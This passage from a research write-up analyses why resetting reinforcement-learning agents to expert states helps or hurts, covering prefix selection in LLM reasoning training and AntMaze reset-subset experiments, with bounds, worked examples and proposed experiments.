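- $d_t$ is the probability that the model continues the prefix to a correct solution different from the reference.
- $S_t$ is the *surprisal* of the rest of the reference, the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. It is large when the model would be unlikely to write that text.

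The prefix doesn't affect the first term, and the last always lies between $-1/e$ and 0. The best prefix is therefore roughly the one with the largest product $d_t S_t$. An example with invented numbers shows why this is often somewhere in the middle:

| Prefix | $d_t$ | $S_t$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |
| Nearly complete | 0.70 | 10 | 7 |

The model succeeds most often when it starts from the nearly complete prefix, but most of the resulting solution still comes from the reference. It fails more often when it starts from the medium prefix, but it then has more of its own work to learn from.

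Wang and colleagues let the algorithm learn how much to reveal, using a few levels shared across all problems. Late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, longer prefixes, which left about a quarter of the surprisal, succeeded 43.8% of the time, while shorter ones, which left about half, succeeded 23.7% of the time. The shorter prefixes scored higher when each success was weighted by the share of surprisal left (0.099 against 0.080). The algorithm favoured the longer prefixes for much of training, then moved towards the shorter ones. This resembles a reverse curriculum, in which the start moves away from the goal as the learner improves.

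When they removed the weighting and selected prefixes by success alone, the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 12 attempts fell from 70.0% to 64.0% on this model and from 67.3% to 63.3% on a smaller one.

They also compared three uses of the same reference solutions and extra attempts on the smaller model. The test set had 150 problems:

| Response when every initial attempt fails | Problems solved at least once in 12 attempts |
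|---|---|
| Insert the reference solution | 85 |
| Make eight more attempts from the beginning | 90 |
| Make eight more attempts from selected prefixes | 101 |

The last two methods had the same number of extra attempts, so the advantage of the prefixes doesn't come from more sampling. Some of it may come from the reference solution rather than the starting points, because the prefix method used that solution when all eight attempts failed, and the method that started from the beginning had no such fallback.

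Wang and colleagues' method also differs from an ordinary reset because it trains the model on the whole accepted solution, including the prefix. This is a disadvantage when the prefix is unfamiliar. A robot reset to an expert state usually learns only from what it does next, so the tradeoff in their formula doesn't carry over exactly. But their experiments show that a high success rate from a starting point is a poor guide to how much the learner gains by practising there.

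## Why do some subsets of expert states suffice while others hurt?

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave this question open. They suspect that some states need less practice than others, but they don't formalize or test the idea. Several other explanations are possible, and more than one may be right. The bounds, worked examples and proposed experiments below are unpublished. They apply standard arguments to the maze experiment, in which resets to short trajectories worked and resets to long ones failed.

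An explanation has to account for both results and for why the full set worked as well as the short subset, even though it included every long trajectory.

### A bound for partial coverage

The standard guarantee becomes vacuous if the resets miss any state that the comparison policy visits, even one it rarely enters. Treating covered and uncovered states separately gives a more useful bound. Let $S$ be a set of covered states, and let $g(s)$ again be the largest advantage available to the learner in state $s$. By the performance difference lemma, the learner's shortfall from a comparison policy $\pi$ is at most $H$ times the average of $g$ over the states $\pi$ visits. That average splits into two parts:

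$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}[g(s)] = \sum_{s\in S} d^{\pi}(s)\,g(s) + \sum_{s\notin S} d^{\pi}(s)\,g(s) \;\le\; C_S\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[g(s)] + d^{\pi}(\text{outside } S)\,\max_{s\notin S} g(s)$$

$$\text{with}\quad C_S = \max_{s\in S}\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

The first term is the error at the reset states, multiplied by a coefficient for the covered states alone. The second is the share of time that $\pi$ spends outside $S$, multiplied by the largest advantage there. Lemma E.3 of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues bounds the same average for the expert, but its argument for offline data requires a finite ratio in every state the expert visits, while the split requires one only inside $S$.

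Suppose the resets cover the states where the expert spends 60% of its time, in the same proportions as the expert. Each of these states then has $1/0.6$ times its usual weight, so $C_S = 0.6$. The coefficient can be below 1 because it ignores the uncovered states. If the average advantage at the reset states is 0.01, the bound depends almost entirely on what happens elsewhere:

| Largest advantage outside $S$ | Covered part | Uncovered part | Total | Shortfall over 100 steps |
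|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.014 | at most 1.4 points |
| 5 | 0.006 | 2 | about 2 | no useful limit |

With perfect coverage and the same training error, the limit would be 1 point, so leaving out 40% of the expert's time adds very little to the limit in the first row. In the second row, the formula gives a limit of about 200 points, which is more than the 100 points available.

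The analyst can choose $S$ to minimize the bound. In the earlier four-region maze, a region with a reset weight of 0.001 had a ratio of 100, which made the standard bound useless. Moving that region outside $S$ reduces the coefficient to about 0.9. The expert spends a tenth of its time in the region, so if the largest advantage there is 0.02, the region adds 0.002 to the bound. The total is then $0.009 + 0.002 = 0.011$ per step, or 1.1 points over 100 steps.

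Using the largest advantage is also pessimistic. If the advantage is 5 only in states where the expert spends 1% of its time, and at most 0.02 in the other uncovered states, the total is about 0.064 instead of 2. A few difficult states can therefore account for most of the bound.

This fits both results if, in the states it never started from, the short-subset learner had little left to improve and the long-subset learner had a lot. But an upper bound can't prove that a learner will fail. The long-subset learner may instead have failed because it never learned to act well even in its own reset states, which would make the first term large.

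One could distinguish these cases by restoring the simulator to several points along a recording that leads to the test goal and measuring how often the trained policy succeeds from each. Suppose it succeeds in 10% of runs from step 300 and 90% from step 350. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the recorded actions between those steps have a total advantage of 0.8, so the policy falls short there. If the long-trajectory policy succeeds from its own reset states but fails elsewhere, the likely problem is coverage. If it also fails from its own reset states, training from those states did not work.

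### Gaps between reset states

The bound doesn't explain why a learner would do well or badly in states without resets. Perhaps the learner can search its way across a short gap between reset states but not a long one.

Consider a chain of 20 steps with two actions at each step. The right action moves the learner forward, the wrong one ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end. The learner trains backwards from the end and guesses every action it hasn't yet learned. If $k$ unknown actions separate a reset state from the part it has already learned, an attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^k$ and the learner needs $2^k$ tries on average. Adding these up for each set of resets gives:

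| Reset states | Calculation | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | $20 \times 2$ | 40 |
| Every fifth state, including the start | $4 \times 2^5$ | 128 |
| The start and the last ten | $10 \times 2 + 2^{10}$ | 1,044 |
| The first ten | $2^{11} + 9 \times 2$ | 2,066 |
| The start alone | $2^{20}$ | 1,048,576 |

With four evenly spaced reset states, the learner needs 128 tries, only about three times as many as with all 20. The longest gap matters more than the number of states. If the gaps between the four were 14, 2, 2 and 2 steps, the learner would need 16,396 tries. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar exponential dependence on the gap between starting points in a simplified navigation task.

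How close the states are to the goal matters relatively little. The set with the last ten states needs about half as many tries as the set with the first ten, a small difference compared with the million tries needed when resetting only to the start. The resets also have to include the start. If they cover only the last ten states, the learner masters those moves in 20 tries but never practises the first ten. If it still guesses those at random, only one in 1,024 attempts from the start succeeds.

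The maze learners drew their starting states at random instead of working backwards. In the chain, random starts require more tries, but not exponentially many. With all 20 states available, one reset in 20 lands at the edge of the part already learned, and half of those attempts succeed. The learner therefore needs at most 40 tries per move on average, or 800 in total.

Gaps also do less harm in a real maze because an ant that takes a wrong turn can usually walk back. A learner that starts before a gap and walks into it gets some training inside it, because Swamy and colleagues' implementation trains on every state the learner visits after the reset. The algorithms they analyse improve the policy only at the reset state. Training on the later states as well could weaken their guarantee by a factor of $H$ in the worst case, though they say the benefits often outweigh this drawback.

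The learned reward can make an even larger difference. Suppose the discriminator gives a point for every correct move in the chain. The learner then finds out immediately whether a move was right, so it can learn forwards from the start in at most 40 tries on average. A gap that would take a million tries to cross with the task's own reward would then be easy.

But a dense reward helps only if it leads the learner in the right direction. Ren and colleagues found that during the first 100,000 steps of training, the discriminator kept detecting new differences between the expert and the learner. The reward therefore kept changing while the learner was slowly improving on it, which increased the interaction needed. In AntMaze, the demonstrations also lead to many destinations, so a reward for moving like the demonstrator may lead the learner away from the test goal.

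It is hard to tell whether gaps explain the maze results. A trajectory includes every state it passes through, so a gap can appear only where no trajectory in the subset goes. The start is an obvious place to look. *Planning Transformer* (2024) describes the AntMaze test as always starting at the bottom left of the maze, with the goal at the top right. Ren and colleagues' smaller samples of the data had very few states in that starting corner, if both descriptions use the same orientation.

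However, a gap near the start would not explain the difference between the subsets well. The short trajectories worked, even though they concentrate closer to the goals and so seem more likely than the long ones to leave such a gap. Gaps could explain both results only if the long subset missed an essential stretch elsewhere, perhaps close to the test goal.

Researchers could test this by removing reset states from a band of corridor while leaving the rest of the full set unchanged:

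- They could widen the band and count how many more practice steps the learner needs. If gaps matter, the cost should grow with the width of the band.
- They could move the band along the route. The cost should depend more on its width than on its distance from the goal.
- They could repeat the runs with the task's own reward. The cost should then grow faster, because the learner would get no guidance inside the band.

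Keeping only every 50th state from each recording would remove 98% of the reset states but leave no long gap along any route, so the learner should do about as well as with the full set.

### Covering a faster policy

The short subset may fail to cover the demonstrator's route and still cover a better one. PSDP competes with any policy in its class that the resets cover, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues explain, so we can choose the comparison policy that makes the bound smallest:

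$$J(\pi_E,r) - J(\hat\pi,r) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\left[\, J(\pi_E,r) - J(\pi,r) + H\,C_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[g(s)] \,\right], \qquad C_{\pi} = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

Comparing the learner with $\pi$ instead of the demonstrator lowers the benchmark reward by $J(\pi_E,r) - J(\pi,r)$, which is negative if $\pi$ earns more than the demonstrator.

Suppose the direct route to the goal uses corridors A and B, while many demonstrations wander into corridor C. A direct policy spends half its time in A and half in B. The following reset weights are invented, with 40% of the recorded states in short trajectories:

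| Reset states | A | B | C | Coefficient for the direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Long | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | infinite |
| Full | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 3.1 |

This pattern would fit all three results. The short and full sets both cover the direct route, and the long set misses half of it. The short set would cover the direct policy better than the full set, although its coefficient for the demonstrator's own states would be 2.8 instead of 1.

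This explanation is plausible because the demonstrator in the recordings is usually walking somewhere other than the test goal. *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) lists an average reward per trajectory, out of a maximum of 1, of 0.125 for the Medium diverse data and 0.2 for the Medium play data, so about one in eight and one in five recordings, respectively, earned the reward. The table has no entries for the Large maze, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports an average score above 10 out of 100 for every AntMaze dataset except Umaze-diverse. If the Large recordings are similar to the Medium ones, a policy that reliably reaches the test goal would easily outperform the demonstrator on the task's own reward.

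The learned reward poses a serious problem for this explanation. Ren and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to match the expert, on average, under the rewards the discriminator produces during training. Suppose the discriminator assigns 1 point to every step in corridor C. In a 100-step episode, the expert earns 56 points and the direct policy earns none, so a learner that only matched the direct policy would score far below the expert in that round. The direct route is therefore a good substitute only if the learned rewards usually favour reaching the test goal, or if the learner can succeed at the task without meeting the guarantee's conditions.

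The test goal may also be unusually easy to learn. *Planning Transformer* reports better performance with the fixed goal at the top right than with random goals, and attributes the difference to the ant's bias towards that corner. Learning to reach that corner may require less coverage than learning to reach goals throughout the maze.

Researchers could check this explanation by keeping the short subset as the source of resets and training learners for several different goals. If the subset works because it covers one direct route, it should fail when the route to a new goal uses corridors it misses, while the full set should still work. They could also record the states visited by a successful policy trained on the full set, divide the maze into small regions, and calculate the coefficient for each subset. If the explanation is right, the short subset should cover the regions that policy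 visits, and the long subset should miss some of them.

### States where many actions are good enough

Some stretches of the route may need no resets because almost any reasonable action works there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe this as a question about the density of "good enough" actions under the learner's advantage function. One way to make the idea precise is to choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ and measure the share of actions whose advantage is within $\epsilon$ of the best:

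$$m_{\epsilon}(s) = \Pr_{a \sim \text{uniform}}\left[\, \max_{a'} A^{\hat\pi}(s,a') - A^{\hat\pi}(s,a) \le \epsilon \,\right]$$

When the share of acceptable actions is high, an untrained learner will probably choose one. In the 20-step chain, the share was one half at every step. Suppose instead that 18 steps cross open floor, where 90% of actions are acceptable, and the other two are junctions, where half are. A learner that always starts at the beginning succeeds with probability $0.9^{18} \times 0.5^2$, or about 0.038. It needs about 27 tries on average, compared with more than a million in the original chain.

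In the maze, the difficult states are probably the junctions, since the ant only has to keep moving between them. *MO2* (2022), which used the Large diverse data to learn reusable skills, identifies the junctions as the bottlenecks because different goals require different corridors.

Many routes through a corridor may work, but walking is hard for the ant because most combinations of its eight torques don't produce a walk. The learner needs another way to acquire a good gait in places where it never starts. Behavioural cloning provides one, because every learner trained on the full dataset before it began to practise.

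The cloning may have continued during practice. In their AntMaze runs, Swamy and colleagues still drew about half of the training data from the demonstrations. For demonstrated states, they used the current discriminator's scores and penalized the policy for departing from the recorded actions. They didn't apply that penalty to the learner's own states. The policy therefore received regular updates in every part of the demonstrations, including the parts with no resets. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used the same kind of optimizer but don't specify whether their updates also included expert data.

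The ant can also learn a gait by generalizing. Only two of the 29 numbers in its state give its horizontal position, and the same leg movements work in any straight corridor, so practice near the goals can improve its walking in corridors on the other side of the maze. The theory that uses a separate ratio for each state doesn't account for this transfer.

Some evidence suggests that the play task tolerates small errors. The learner with short resets matched the one with the full set even though the evaluation included random actions. But each random action lasted only a fraction of a second, and the policy could correct it immediately. A policy that repeatedly chooses poor actions over a long stretch could still fail.

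This explanation accounts well for the short subset's success but not for the long subset's failure. Both learners cloned the same dataset, and long trajectories contain plenty of walking. For it to explain that failure, the long subset would also have to miss the places where the choice of action matters, such as a junction or the final approach to the goal. Alternatively, its resets could have interfered with what the learner had already learned through cloning.

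Two experiments would separate these possibilities:

- **Limit the cloning data.** Researchers could clone only the trajectories in the reset subset, both before and during practice, while training the discriminator on the full dataset as before. If the short subset then failed, cloning had been making up for the missing resets.
- **Compare junctions with corridors.** They could reset one learner to states around junctions and another to the same number of states in the middle of corridors. If good-enough actions explain the result, the junction learner should do much better. If only the size of the gaps matters, two sets with equal gaps should perform about the same.

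### Practice wasted on long trajectories

The long trajectories may also provide poor starting points. Some could show the ant wandering far from the test goal or lying on its back. Starting from states that the learner would rarely reach in a real attempt wastes practice, just as starting from unreachable states does in misspecified problems.

Length may be a good indicator of failure, because early termination of an AntMaze episode implies success, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

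The Medium datasets fit this pattern. *Skill Decision Transformer* lists 1,137 trajectories in the diverse data and 1,204 in the play data. With about a million steps in each dataset, the averages are roughly 880 and 830 steps. If no trajectory exceeds 1,000 steps, simple arithmetic limits how many can be shorter than 500:

| Dataset | Average reward | Trajectories under 500 steps | Share of all states in them |
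|---|---|---|---|
| Medium diverse | 0.125 | at most 24% | at most 14% |
| Medium play | 0.20 | at most 34% | at most 20% |

Most of these trajectories are therefore long, and most earn no reward. The Large data may be different, since trajectories in the first release of its diverse dataset averaged only 140 steps. If the release used in the reset experiment follows the Medium pattern, its subset of short trajectories is probably small and contains an unusually high share of successful runs.

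Selecting short trajectories could reveal some information about the true reward, because a short recording would suggest that the ant had reached the goal. This would complicate the interpretation of the experiment, since inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to work without access to that reward, and Swamy and colleagues deliberately avoided filtering their data for successful trajectories. Any advantage from this information was too small to make the short subset clearly better than the full set.

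Bad starting points also use up more of the interaction budget than good ones. Suppose a useful practice episode ends after 200 steps, while one from a useless state lasts for all 1,000. Suppose also that 10% of short-trajectory states and 80% of long-trajectory states are useless, and that the short trajectories contain 15% of all states. A million steps of practice would then give:

| Reset states | Useless resets | Total episodes | Useful episodes |
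|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 3,571 | 3,214 |
| Long | 80% | 1,190 | 238 |
| Full | 69.5% | 1,323 | 403 |

The short subset gives more than 13 times as many useful episodes as the long one, even though its share of useful resets is only 4.5 times as high.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the full set's result. With these numbers, the full set gives only an eighth as many useful episodes as the short subset, but the real learners performed about equally well with both. Waste alone could explain this if about 400 useful episodes were enough and 238 were too few, or if short trajectories made up a much larger share of the data. Otherwise, it is more likely that the long subset lacks some essential states and the full set contains enough of them to be useful.

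Resetting to states where the expert wandered off the direct route may still help, because the learner practices finding its way back, which it may need to do after a mistake. It would get less of this practice if it were reset only to states from clean, successful trajectories.

Researchers could measure which starting points are wasteful instead of judging them by trajectory length. They could run a successful policy several times from each of many long-trajectory states, record how often it reaches the goal, and then train a new learner with resets only to the states from which success is common. This learner should succeed if wasted practice caused the original failure, but it should still fail if the long subset lacks an essential region, because removing bad states can't supply the missing ones. The test requires a policy that already solves the task, so it would help to explain the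 result but wouldn't be a practical way to choose resets.

### Adding a few short-trajectory states to the long subset

An experiment could test whether long-trajectory resets hurt because they leave out necessary states or because they waste practice, without needing a successful policy. Researchers would replace 5% of these resets with resets to short trajectories and change nothing else.

If the long subset lacks essential states, this small change could make a large difference. Any region that the short trajectories cover would get at least 5% of the weight it has in the short subset, so an infinite coefficient could become finite. If wasted practice is the main problem, the change should have little effect. In the example above, the share of useless resets would fall only from 80% to 76.5%, and the number of useful episodes would rise from 238 to 289.

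If the small addition worked, further runs could take the same number of states from just one part of the maze at a time. The explanations make different predictions about which states would help most:

| Explanation | Most effective 5% to add |
|---|---|
| Gaps between resets | States inside the longest stretch that the long subset misses |
| Coverage of a faster policy | Missing states on the direct route to the test goal |
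| Good-enough actions | States at junctions and other places that need precise actions |
| Wasted practice | No small group, because most of the useless resets would remain |

Some states would fit more than one row. For example, a junction on the direct route could help because the learner has to choose carefully there or because the long subset leaves a gap around it. Adding states from a junction off the direct route and from a straight corridor on the direct route would help separate these explanations. Each comparison should use many random seeds and report how many runs solve the maze, since a small addition might make success more common without making it reliable.
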